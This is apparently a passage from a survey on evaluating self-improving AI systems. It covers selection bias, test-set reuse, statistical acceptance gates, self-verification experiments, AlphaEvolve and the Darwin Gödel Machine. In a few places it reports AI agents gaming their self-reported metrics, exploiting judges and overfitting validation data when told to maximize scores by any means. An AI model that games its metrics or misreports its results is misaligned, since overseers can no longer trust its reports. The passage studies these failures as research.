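Developers often test many candidates and keep the one with the highest score, which is usually inflated by luck. If 100 changes are all useless and their luck is independent, the best of them will appear about 2.5 standard errors better than it is, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. On a test of 1,000 tasks, a system that really solves 70% has a standard error of about 1.45 points. The best of 100 such systems would seem to solve 73.6%, and the best of 1,000 nearly 74.7%.

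The inflation in the winner's score grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is smaller when the candidates give similar answers, because chance then affects their scores in similar ways. The developer can remove it by testing only the winner on a fresh set of tasks. The highest scorer may still be the best choice available, but the developer can't tell from its winning score how much it improved, or whether it improved at all.

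*AIRA_2* (2026) discusses experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions, in which AI agents choose their final entry by its score on validation data. Choosing by the hidden test score instead raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. This probably overstates what better selection could achieve, because choosing by test score also favors entries that got lucky on the test. *AIRA_2* attributes the gap partly to reuse of the validation data and partly to agents gaming their self-reported metrics.

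*VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), which had AI models improve systems through their data, training and harness, found a similar mismatch. GPT-6 Astra had the best validation score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, but scored 13.5% on the test set, against 22.4% for Kimi K3. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tried several ways to reduce the gap, but its experiments had too little statistical power to draw strong conclusions about which ones work.

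### What a reused test set gives away

A loop uses scores both to pick a winner and to guide the next proposals, so the proposer can gradually learn about the particular tasks in the test.

Suppose someone who knows nothing about a subject takes a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. They submit 100 sheets of random guesses and see the score of each. They reverse every answer on any sheet that scored below 50%, so that all the sheets are slightly better than chance on this test, and then take the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 60% on this test, compared with about 54% for the best of the 100 sheets, but only 50% on any other test.

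Keeping the test questions secret doesn't prevent this, because the scores carry the information. In Lu's extreme example, the test is a single hidden task out of N, and each of N candidates can do exactly one task, different from the others'. Trying every candidate is certain to produce a pass.

One way to release less information about a held-out data set is Thresholdout, a procedure that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) describe in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The analyst requests scores through Thresholdout instead of using the held-out data directly. For each request, the procedure compares the training and held-out results. If they agree to within a noisy threshold, it returns the training result, which reveals very little about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget.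 It stops answering when the budget runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the limit on how many bad hypotheses this approach can handle grows with the square of the size of the held-out set.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for competitions. A participant receives a new score only when a submission beats their previous best by a large enough margin; otherwise, they see the old score again. The rule withstood practical attacks and worked well on real submissions to Kaggle, a competition website. But *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that if one participant holds M accounts, the test data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grow in proportion to M. A laboratory that runs many agents and pools their results faces much the same requirement.

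In practice, reusing test sets has done less damage than these examples suggest. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reviews the earlier evidence. When Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, accuracy fell, but improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues examined over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting.

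Bertran and colleagues then had Claude agents work on eight machine-learning problems. Agents that learned only whether each submission beat the current best did as well as agents that saw full scores. On the five classification problems, validation scores differed from scores on untouched data by 0.0 to 1.9 points. Small differences are expected because the error margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of the number of forms the yes-or-no feedback can take. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, that number is only about 14 million up to the seventh improvement. With 5,000 validation examples, the guaranteed margin only doubles, from about 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh.

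They also tested whether a fresh agent, given only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (a few words or abbreviations), could reproduce what the first agent had found. It came within 5% of the first agent's result in 38 of 41 cases. A strategy that fits into so few words can't contain much information about individual test examples. But when the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, 38 of 102 recorded improvements had validation scores more than 10% better than their scores on untouched data.

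This is good evidence that ordinary reuse of a large test set is fairly safe when the proposer can't see the data and isn't trying to exploit it. It is weaker evidence about agent benchmarks, which may have dozens or hundreds of tasks, while these problems had at least 5,000 validation examples. A discrepancy of 1.9 points would not cancel out a 10-point gain, but it is larger than the 1-point gains that a mature system might depend on.

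### An error budget for a whole chain of changes

Using fresh tasks for every proposal avoids the errors that come from reusing tasks, but the chance of a false acceptance still grows with the number of proposals tested. If 100 useless proposals each face a fresh test with a 5% false-acceptance rate, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will pass. A developer who wants confidence in the whole chain of proposals needs to limit the total probability of error across all the tests.

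Lu states conditions under which such a budget is valid:

- The developer fixes the candidate, the criterion and the number of tasks before drawing the tasks.
- Both versions run on the same fresh tasks, drawn independently of one another.
- Nobody extends the sample until the candidate passes, unless the test is designed for that.
- Every comparison spends part of the budget, including those that end in rejection.
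- The gain must exceed the sampling margin plus an allowance b for the difference between the test and real use.

If a comparison on m tasks has an error budget of δ, Lu's sampling margin is √(2 ln(1/δ)/m). With δ at 5% and b at zero, an observed gain of 1 point counts only if the comparison uses at least about 60,000 tasks. This is more than the 7,800 calculated earlier because the rule allows for the worst possible variation between tasks. The allowance b is harder to set, because if the test is biased towards the new version while the system gets worse in use, further testing only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

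The system in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) accepts changes based on statistical evidence instead of the proof a Gödel machine requires. It keeps the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement at or below a chosen level, δ. One way to divide δ among the attempts is to give the k-th attempt δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts follow.

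One of its tests works like a bet. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fraction λ of the current stake on each fresh task. If only the new version succeeds, the stake is multiplied by 1 + λ. If only the old version succeeds, it is multiplied by 1 − λ. Otherwise it stays the same. When the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The gate can therefore check the stake after every task and accept the new version as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, which is 40 at the first attempt. With λ at 0.5, ten wins in a row are enough to reach 40, so a large gain can pass after very little testing.

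A revised version of the paper reports a short run on an image-recognition model, using another test that compares the images only one version gets right. The system trained three branches with different learning rates, picked the best on development data and tested it on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of images. The new model alone was right 3,941 times and the old model alone 954 times, so the gate accepted the new model. The next candidate, trained from the accepted model, scored 0.43 points higher on the development data. On fresh draws, the candidate alone was right 401 times and the accepted model alone 405 times, so the gate rejected the candidate. Checks on these 50,000 draws took about a minute of computing, while training took 4.1 hours. Checking therefore need not be the slow part when each observation is a single image.

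In a small numerical problem, Wu and colleagues compared gates of different strictness, starting from a setting that solved 47.2% of tasks. A gate that tested each proposal on only eight tasks made at least one bad acceptance in 76.5% of runs, yet it finished at 75.8%. The statistical gate made no bad acceptances and finished at 77.7%, but it used about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test without a shared error budget did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. In synthetic trials, the shared budget reduced false acceptances, but almost all the ones it avoided were changes with no effect, and the system ended up worse because it rejected more of the useful changes. These are toy problems in which a later change can easily repair an earlier mistake. They suggest that strict error control over a whole chain of changes is worthwhile mainly where mistakes do serious harm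 or are hard to undo.

The amount of testing needed also rises over time, because later attempts get less of the error budget. With at most 512 observations, the probability of accepting one weak but real improvement fell from 28.7% at the 5% significance level to 4.6% at the level used for the tenth attempt. No test could have exceeded 14.6% at that stricter level. Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence from each attempt is limited in strength, a gate of this kind will accept only finitely many changes. Progress can continue only if later attempts gather more evidence or share it in some justified way.

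Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, built a similar gate for an agent that repairs software. The gate compares the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, and by design it may decline every change indefinitely. Sengupta left the gate out of the live runs because it took too long. In a single run with one model, the other parts of the system raised the number of problems solved from 24 to 28 out of 52. Even if the new version still solved all 24 of the earlier problems, the four problems on which the versions differed would all favor the new one by chance one time in 16.

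Cai and colleagues tested the changes that a cautious gate rejected, to measure what it missed. Their agents proposed 288 changes to a harness for data-science programming. On separate audit tasks, 26 to 39% of the proposals met the target, depending on how the agents generated them. Only two of the 288 passed the gate, which used 48 tasks per proposal. One rejected change appeared to add 14.6 points on tasks that the old version failed, but the test results supported a gain of only 3.8 points with confidence, and the gate required 5. Further runs supported a real overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. The percentages are uncertain, and the target allowed considerable changes in results on tasks that the old version had solved, so not every missed proposal was an improvement. Still, this is direct evidence that the loop stalled for lack of testing while it had at least one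 good proposal available.

### When one observation is a training run

The image-recognition run showed that one trained model was better than another, but not that the lower learning rate is a better way to train, which Wu and colleagues treat as a separate claim. Each observation for that second claim is a pair of complete training runs, one with each method, because the result also depends on random choices during training. If the difference between paired runs varies by about as much as the gain, the usual formula gives a requirement of eight pairs. If it varies by twice as much, the requirement is 31 pairs, or 62 training runs. A laboratory can easily do that many runs with small models, but not with its largest.

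So laboratories test changes on small models first. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that small runs alone can never establish that a gain will carry over to a larger scale. Lu's allowance b has the same problem. In one failure the paper cites, small models were used to choose training data, but their predictions stopped being valid once other training settings changed.

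Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to a series of smaller models, that predict how a larger one will perform. They let a developer compare trends across several sizes, which is much more informative than a comparison at one small size. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally affected models in very similar ways even when the small model was 175 times smaller than the large one. Models 370 times smaller tended to predict poorly. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the unreliability of small runs to poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and this sensitivity fades with size. With thorough tuning, scaling laws appear even in small models, although extrapolation from them still has statistical limits. Thorough tuning requires many more small runs, which use up part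 of the compute saved by testing at small scale.

A developer can also test many changes together. Suppose ten changes each add half a point to a 70% baseline. Confirming them separately would take about 131,000 tasks per version for each change. If their effects add up, confirming the combined 5-point gain takes about 1,250 tasks per version, and a single large training run can include all ten. However, the developer learns only whether the changes help overall, not which ones help, and may accept a harmful change if the others outweigh it. This may be reasonable when the aim is a better model soon, but it is less so when each accepted change also alters how the system will produce or judge later changes, because the developer then needs to know what each one does.

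## Experiments on models that check their own answers

Researchers use experiments, rather than the mathematics used for puzzles, to test whether language models can check answers more easily than they can find them. They give a model questions with known answers. The same model or another one then judges the responses without seeing the answer key, and the researchers measure how much the judging helped.

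### How much a model gains by judging itself

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement in a model's results when a judge's scores filter or reweight them. With f for the model that answers and g for the judge,

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here J is the average true score, û_g is the judge's score for an answer, and w turns that score into a weight, for instance 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". The term f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers after weighting. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers a problem about a babysitter's pay five times and gets three right, so its accuracy is 60%. The judge keeps three answers, two of them correct, which raises accuracy to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 points. A large gap is good, even though the name suggests a shortfall, because it means the judging helps a lot.

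A self-improvement loop uses this gain for training. The model writes many answers to each question, judges them, discards those with low scores and trains on the rest. The trained model then starts the next round. The loop works only if the answers vary in quality, the judgements are informative, and the training faithfully reproduces the filtered answers. Each round improves the true score by at least the gap minus whatever is lost in training.

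Song and colleagues measured the gap in models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. These were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In this test, the models reasoned in writing, scored each answer out of ten and kept those that scored at least 8. The relative gap is the share of the distance to a perfect score that filtering closes, averaged over the questions.

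| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8 | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7 | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14 | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32 | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72 | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

The gap in points shows no clear trend with model size, but the relative gap grows with pretraining compute. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. Larger models make fewer mistakes and catch a larger share of them, which supports the optimists. The trend is less regular than the paper's word "monotonically" suggests, since the 7-billion-parameter model here does worse than the 4-billion one. The trend also disappeared in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. These are old models limited to short answers, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current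 systems.

Using one model to answer and another to judge separates the two abilities. With one method of judging, using the largest Qwen-2 model as the judge raised the smallest model's results by 24.9 points, while using the smallest as the judge lowered the largest model's results by 4.1 points. A given judge helps less as the answering model gets stronger, because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

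### Tasks where judging adds little

On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the Qwen-2 models answered 7 to 41% correctly, and judging their own answers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. One would expect this if recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

The sudoku results are more surprising, because a short program can check a finished grid and the general puzzle is a standard example in complexity theory of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. On 4-by-4 grids, only the largest models, with 70 billion parameters or more, gained noticeably from checking their own solutions. The largest Qwen-2 model went from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter model stayed at about 2%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' training text included many examples of mathematics being checked but few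 of sudoku. So even when a task is easy to check in principle, a particular model may be unable to check it.

The gap can also appear on tasks without an answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 models, choosing among their own creative writing drafts, could pick ones that were better than their average. The gap grew with the number of drafts and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality score used in place of an answer key.

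### Why repeated rounds stop helping

When Song and colleagues ran the whole loop on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. Part of the first round's gain came from the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning.

A loop can run out of improvements, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the judge keeps a share a of the right answers to a question and a share b of the wrong ones. The formula for the share of accepted changes that are real then implies that each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b. If the judge keeps right answers three times as often as wrong ones, a model that starts with 20% right answers rises to 43%, 69% and 87% over three rounds. If the judge keeps wrong answers twice as often, the model falls from 20%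 to 11%, 6% and 3%. After enough rounds, the model gives nearly the same answer to each question every time, right or wrong, so the judge has almost no differing answers to choose between.

Over the rounds of the experiment, the model became more likely to be right on a single attempt but less likely to get at least one right answer in many attempts, a sign that its answers had become less varied. The loss of variety also occurred with a stronger model as judge, but not when the researchers filtered with the answer key, which never keeps a wrong answer.

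These results fit the weak form of the thesis, since the loop stalled without an outside signal, but they do not show how much outside signal a loop needs. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) analyse a model that trains each round on a mixture of its own output and outside data. If outside data make up a share α of the mixture, and training reproduces the mixture exactly, each round multiplies the model's remaining error by 1 − α. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a tenth of the error remains after nine rounds, and the error keeps falling towards zero even though the outside share does too. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its starting value. Real training does not reproduce the mixture exactly, but the analysis suggests that a loop may need only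 a small share of outside data, provided that share does not shrink too quickly.

### Finding a right answer and picking it

Coverage is the share of problems on which at least one of a model's attempts is right, and selection is picking out that attempt. In 2024, work on repeated sampling, including *Large Language Monkeys* by Brown and colleagues, drew attention to the difference. A model that usually fails may still succeed once in many attempts, which is enough if a perfect checker is available. Without a perfect checker, somebody has to recognize which attempt is right.

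*Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) reports how often a model solved each of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 32 attempts. The model failed every attempt on three problems, so selecting among its answers could not have helped. It solved one problem only once and three others only three times each. Voting for the most common answer tends to fail on problems solved this rarely, unless the wrong answers are scattered widely.

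In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain measured how often newer models fail to pick a right answer when their own attempts include one. GPT-5.4-mini made eight attempts at each of 86 AIME problems. At least one attempt was right on 47 problems (54.7%), but the model picked a right answer on only 36 (41.9%).

Sampling headroom is the difference between accuracy on one attempt and coverage over all attempts, which is the most that selection could add. Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its headroom, which implies a single-attempt accuracy of about 35% and headroom of about 20 points. Selecting answers by its own judgement gained the model about 7 of those points, so the generation-verification gap was positive, but it missed the other 13. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom.

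Jain calls this loss a "structural ceiling" on self-improvement with a single model and says the loss grows as models get better at generating answers. The evidence is that the stronger of the two models lost more points. But two models cannot establish a trend, and a model with more headroom will lose more points even if it recovers the same share of that headroom. If headroom grows from 20 to 30 points and the model recovers 40% each time, the loss grows from 12 to 18 points with no decline in the model's ability to judge answers.

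The study also tested judges from outside the model's family. Compared with self-selection, a stronger judge raised the score by 3.5 points and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. On 86 problems, those are net changes of three problems and two. Even if the stronger judge gained three problems and lost none, chance alone would produce that result one time in eight. Song and colleagues found effects in the same direction when they paired models of different sizes, and their results are better evidence than these figures.

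The abstract is on the website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, but the paper is probably not from the main conference. The abstract's wording matches the theme of ICML's *3rd AI for Math Workshop* (2026), which accepted short papers after double-blind review and did not publish them in formal proceedings.

How the model makes its choice also matters. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) had models compare answers two at a time on several separate aspects. In the main set-up, smaller models from the same family judged the answers of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a further experiment, two models judged their own answers. On harder benchmarks, including a set of chess problems, their choices beat the other selection methods tested. Majority voting stayed competitive on AIME, where the models were already accurate. Some of the loss that Jain measured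 may come from the way the model was asked to choose, though beating other selection methods does not mean recovering all the headroom.

### Self-correction and over-optimization since 2023

Asking a model to find and fix its own mistakes was popular in 2023. That year, Huang and colleagues showed that language models largely failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Chen and colleagues report that nearly all the newer systems in their survey get criticism from an outside signal, such as running the code or looking up a source. Self-correction without outside feedback is still somewhat useful when there are explicit constraints that the model can check.

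*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models reliably corrected errors in text from other sources but failed to correct errors in their own output. A model may thus have the knowledge to fix a mistake but not apply it to its own work.

Also in 2023, Gao and colleagues studied what happens when a model is optimized against a fixed reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) recounts that the reward model's score kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

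Imperfect judging does not by itself cause that fall. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* also simulates a judge whose scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, with well-behaved random errors. Picking this judge's favorite out of N answers gives ρ times the improvement that a perfect judge would give. At a correlation of 0.5, the judge's pick from 100 answers is about 1.25 standard deviations better than average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect judge. Adding more answers always helps, but quality rises more slowly than it would with a perfect judge.

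True quality falls when the judge has a flaw that some answers exploit. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worthless but gets the top score. A batch of 10 contains such an answer only about 1% of the time, so a small search will usually find a good answer. A batch of 1,000 contains one about 63% of the time, and a batch of 10,000 almost always does. Training can reach such answers faster than random sampling because rewarding one makes similar answers more likely.

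Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found a related effect without any training. When a model revised its answers in response to its own criticism over many rounds, the scores it gave itself rose while its accuracy stayed flat. They addressed this by training the judge.

### Training models to judge

Training a model to solve problems does not necessarily make it better at judging solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some copies of three Qwen2.5 models only to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. The table shows how accurately each copy then judged solutions written by a different model.

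| Parameters (billions) | Before training (%) | Trained to solve (%) | Trained to judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

For the two smaller models, training to solve either didn't improve judging or made it worse. The 7-billion-parameter model is an exception to the paper's general claim, because training to solve improved its judging almost as much as training to judge did. Training to judge also made the models good at solving. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the copies trained to judge scored 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4%, against 20.2, 28.5 and 38.9% for those trained to solve. The largest model also wrote only about a quarter as much text per problem when trained to judge as when trained to solve.

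Wu and Raghunathan trained a model to accept or reject solutions and to explain what is wrong with them. Their method uses the fact that models find mistakes more easily when given a correct solution. One copy of the model gets the problem, an attempt and the correct solution, and comments on the attempt. A second copy gets only the problem and the attempt, and learns to produce the comments the first would make. It also receives a reward for correct verdicts, and after training it can judge attempts without the correct solution.

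The gains were largest on science questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 32 of its initial attempts. It solved 1.5% of these on fresh attempts without a judge, 2.1% with its own untrained judging and 21.0% with the trained judge. On somewhat easier questions, it solved 11.5%, 11.4% and 42.4% under the same three conditions. A model about 30 times larger solved 8.0% of the harder set and 23.6% of the easier set without a judge, but the comparison is uneven because the small model could revise its answer many times. On the hardest mathematics problems, the small model solved only 5.5% even with the trained judge.

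A comment can lead the model to a solution that was not among its samples, which selection alone cannot do. Wu and Raghunathan gave the model perfect verdicts to isolate the effect of the comments. An untrained judge's comments raised accuracy on the easier mathematics problems by 5.2 points, and a trained judge's comments added 3.2 more. This fits Lu's finding that counterexamples make a search more efficient, although a judge's comments may be wrong.

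Smaller models could also learn to judge answers. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 26.4% of the same problems with a trained 4-billion-parameter judge, compared with 27.4% with a trained judge of its own size. A trained 1.7-billion-parameter judge did about as well as an untrained 8-billion-parameter one. A weaker model can therefore usefully judge a stronger one after the right training, so Jain's finding about weaker judges is not a general rule.

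Wu and Raghunathan then trained the answering model with the judge's comments, after ordinary training had stopped helping. Its first-attempt accuracy without the judge rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the others. The same number of extra steps of ordinary training did not improve accuracy. In a further test on both groups of problems, training with comments from the model itself, acting as an untrained judge, raised first-attempt accuracy from 23.7% to 29.8%. The trained judge's comments raised it to 31.2%, so practice at revising accounts for most of the gain. The trained judge made more difference when the model could revise its answers in use. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 43.3% with the trained judge and 39.4% with the untrained one.

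These are the strongest results against the idea that self-checking has a fixed limit. But the self-improvement loop was not closed, because the training rewarded answers that matched a reference key, and Wu and Raghunathan used the judge to train the answering model for only one round.

Combining several weak judges is another way to improve a gate. Suppose half the answers are right, and each of two judges passes 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Either judge alone raises the share of right answers to 67%. If their errors are independent, keeping only the answers that both pass raises it to 80%, because only 16% of the wrong answers get through, but this also rejects 36% of the right answers instead of 20%. If the judges make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing. Song and colleagues found that judgements obtained by prompting the same 7-billion-parameter model in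 different ways correlated only loosely (0.18 to 0.39), and that requiring an answer to pass several of these checks generally improved the results.

Judging also takes compute. *FABSVer* (2026) points out that training with k solutions per question and m separate judgements of each solution takes k(1 + m) model runs per question instead of k. With eight solutions and four judgements of each, that is 40 runs instead of eight. *FABSVer* avoids the extra runs by having the model produce each solution and its judgement in a single run, but the judgement is then no longer independent of the solution.

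### From answers to changes in a system

All the mathematics and science experiments described above depend on known answers. Researchers use these answers to measure how well the judging works, and the most successful methods also use them in training. A laboratory choosing the best of eight proposed changes to a training method has no known answer, and can get one only by running the experiments that the judge was supposed to replace. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether their method extends to other tasks that become easier to judge with a suitable reference.

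A laboratory's records of past experiments might serve as a partial answer key. The laboratory could train a model to predict from a description of a change whether it had helped, then test the model on changes whose results it had never seen. The model would probably be least reliable on ideas unlike those already tried, which are the most valuable ones to judge correctly.

A mathematics problem also comes with a fixed standard of what counts as correct, whereas someone has to write the standard for a change to an AI system. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that models are worse at writing such a standard than at applying one. When models listed the acceptable answers to a task, their main mistake was leaving some out. Reviewers easily overlook these omissions because nothing on the list is wrong. A check based on such a list would reject good changes, and a high score on AIME is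 weak evidence that a model can avoid this mistake.

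## Systems that improve code and designs against an automatic score

For some engineering problems, a person can write a short program that fully measures success. A language model can then propose thousands of changes, and a computer can score them without anyone judging each one. Evolutionary program search does this by keeping a population of programs, having a model rewrite some of the better ones, and scoring the results.

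### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is a prominent system of this kind. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function, which takes a candidate and returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). The starting program can be crude, but it has to run. Markers in the code show which parts the system may change, and everything else, including the evaluation function, stays as the user wrote it.

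Each cycle has four steps:

1. The system draws a parent program from its archive, along with some other past programs for inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided.
2. A language model replies with edits, each of which quotes a passage of the parent and gives a replacement. The system applies them to produce a candidate.
3. The evaluator runs the candidate and scores it. This can happen in stages, so that only candidates that do well on quick tests go on to expensive ones.
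4. The candidate enters the archive with its scores. The archive favors good programs but also keeps varied ones, so the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications of numbers. For two 4-by-4 matrices, the method taught in school takes 64 multiplications, and a method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49. The evaluator ran each program from several random starts and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. It also rounded the entries of each method to whole or half numbers so that it could confirm the method exactly. After 15 edits, the search produced a method that takes 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers.

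Anyone can check a matrix multiplication method by multiplying it out. AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 other mathematical problems whose solutions can be checked directly. Most of them ask for an object with some extreme property. AlphaEvolve matched the best known object on about 75% of the problems and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way to make 593 equal spheres touch a central sphere, one more than the previous record. The proxy score and the true score are the same for these problems, so a higher score can't be due to luck.

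AlphaEvolve can check each candidate more thoroughly than its predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch drew millions of samples from small language models and needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve's proposals are better, so it needs only thousands of samples and can spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating each one. Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time on two mathematical problems. The search did worse with only a small language model, without the background in the prompt, or when every prompt contained the original program instead of earlier successes. The evaluator stayed the same, so these differences came from the proposals.

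People still have to build the evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a follow-up on AlphaEvolve, notes that the user typically provides it. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards needed to guide it to valid solutions. Much of the verification work happens before the first cycle, and the number of candidates scored per hour doesn't measure it.

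### Gains in Google's own infrastructure

Google also used AlphaEvolve on four parts of its computing infrastructure. In the table, a kernel is a low-level routine that runs on an AI chip, and tiling means dividing a large matrix multiplication into blocks that suit the chip. A TPU is Google's AI chip, and FlashAttention is a fast implementation of a central operation in language models.

| Component | What the search tried to improve | Reported result | Further check |
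|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | Use of capacity in a simulator of Google's data centers | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Recent workloads not used in the search, then measurements after deployment |
| Tiling rule for a kernel used to train Gemini | Running time on real chips | Kernel 23% faster on average, training time down 1% | Input sizes not used in the search |
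| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Area and power use | Removed unnecessary bits | Functional verification and review by chip designers |
| FlashAttention code for graphics processors | Running time | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Random inputs, then confirmation by human experts for all inputs |

An engineer can measure all of these goals without asking anyone's opinion. For the first two components, the candidates also could not produce wrong results. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, and the tiling rule changes only how the chip divides up a calculation. A bad candidate would waste capacity or time, but the gate did not have to establish that the output was right. It did have to establish this for the circuit and the FlashAttention code, and people took part in the final check.

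All the figures come from Google. The scheduling result has the strongest support because measurements across Google's machines agreed with the simulator. The circuit result is the weakest because other design tools later found the same simplification independently.

The kernel result is a small case of recursion, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and sped up Gemini's training. It also illustrates Amdahl's law. If 23% faster means the kernels finish in 1/1.23 of the time, they take 19% less time, so a 1% overall saving implies that they took up only about 5% of training time. Even so, engineers got this result in days of automated experiments instead of months of work.

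### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, while the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) rewrites its own harness. It uses tests on coding benchmarks in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. The system started with a simple coding agent built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent could rewrite its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but could not change the language model or the procedure that selects and stores agents.

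In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent agent from its archive. It is more likely to pick agents with higher scores and fewer working children. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The system then tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

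This gate is very loose, because the score influences which agents have descendants but does not decide which changes survive. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice by pointing to their best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in software projects. Its line of descent includes two changes that lowered the score, at iterations 4 and 56, and a gate that required an improvement at every step would have blocked that path. However, a score on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so an apparent drop may be due to chance.

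The tasks came from two benchmarks built by people outside the project, SWE-bench and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. Each agent first attempted 10 tasks, and agents that passed this stage attempted 50 more. On SWE-bench, agents that then scored above 40% and ranked among the top two continued to a total of 200 tasks. The table compares the starting agent with the best one found.

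| Test | Starting agent (%) | Best agent found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| SWE-bench, model changed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, model changed to o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

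On Polyglot, the gain fell by almost a third, from 24 points on the search tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark. Some loss is normal after picking the best of many candidates, and the remaining gain is still large.

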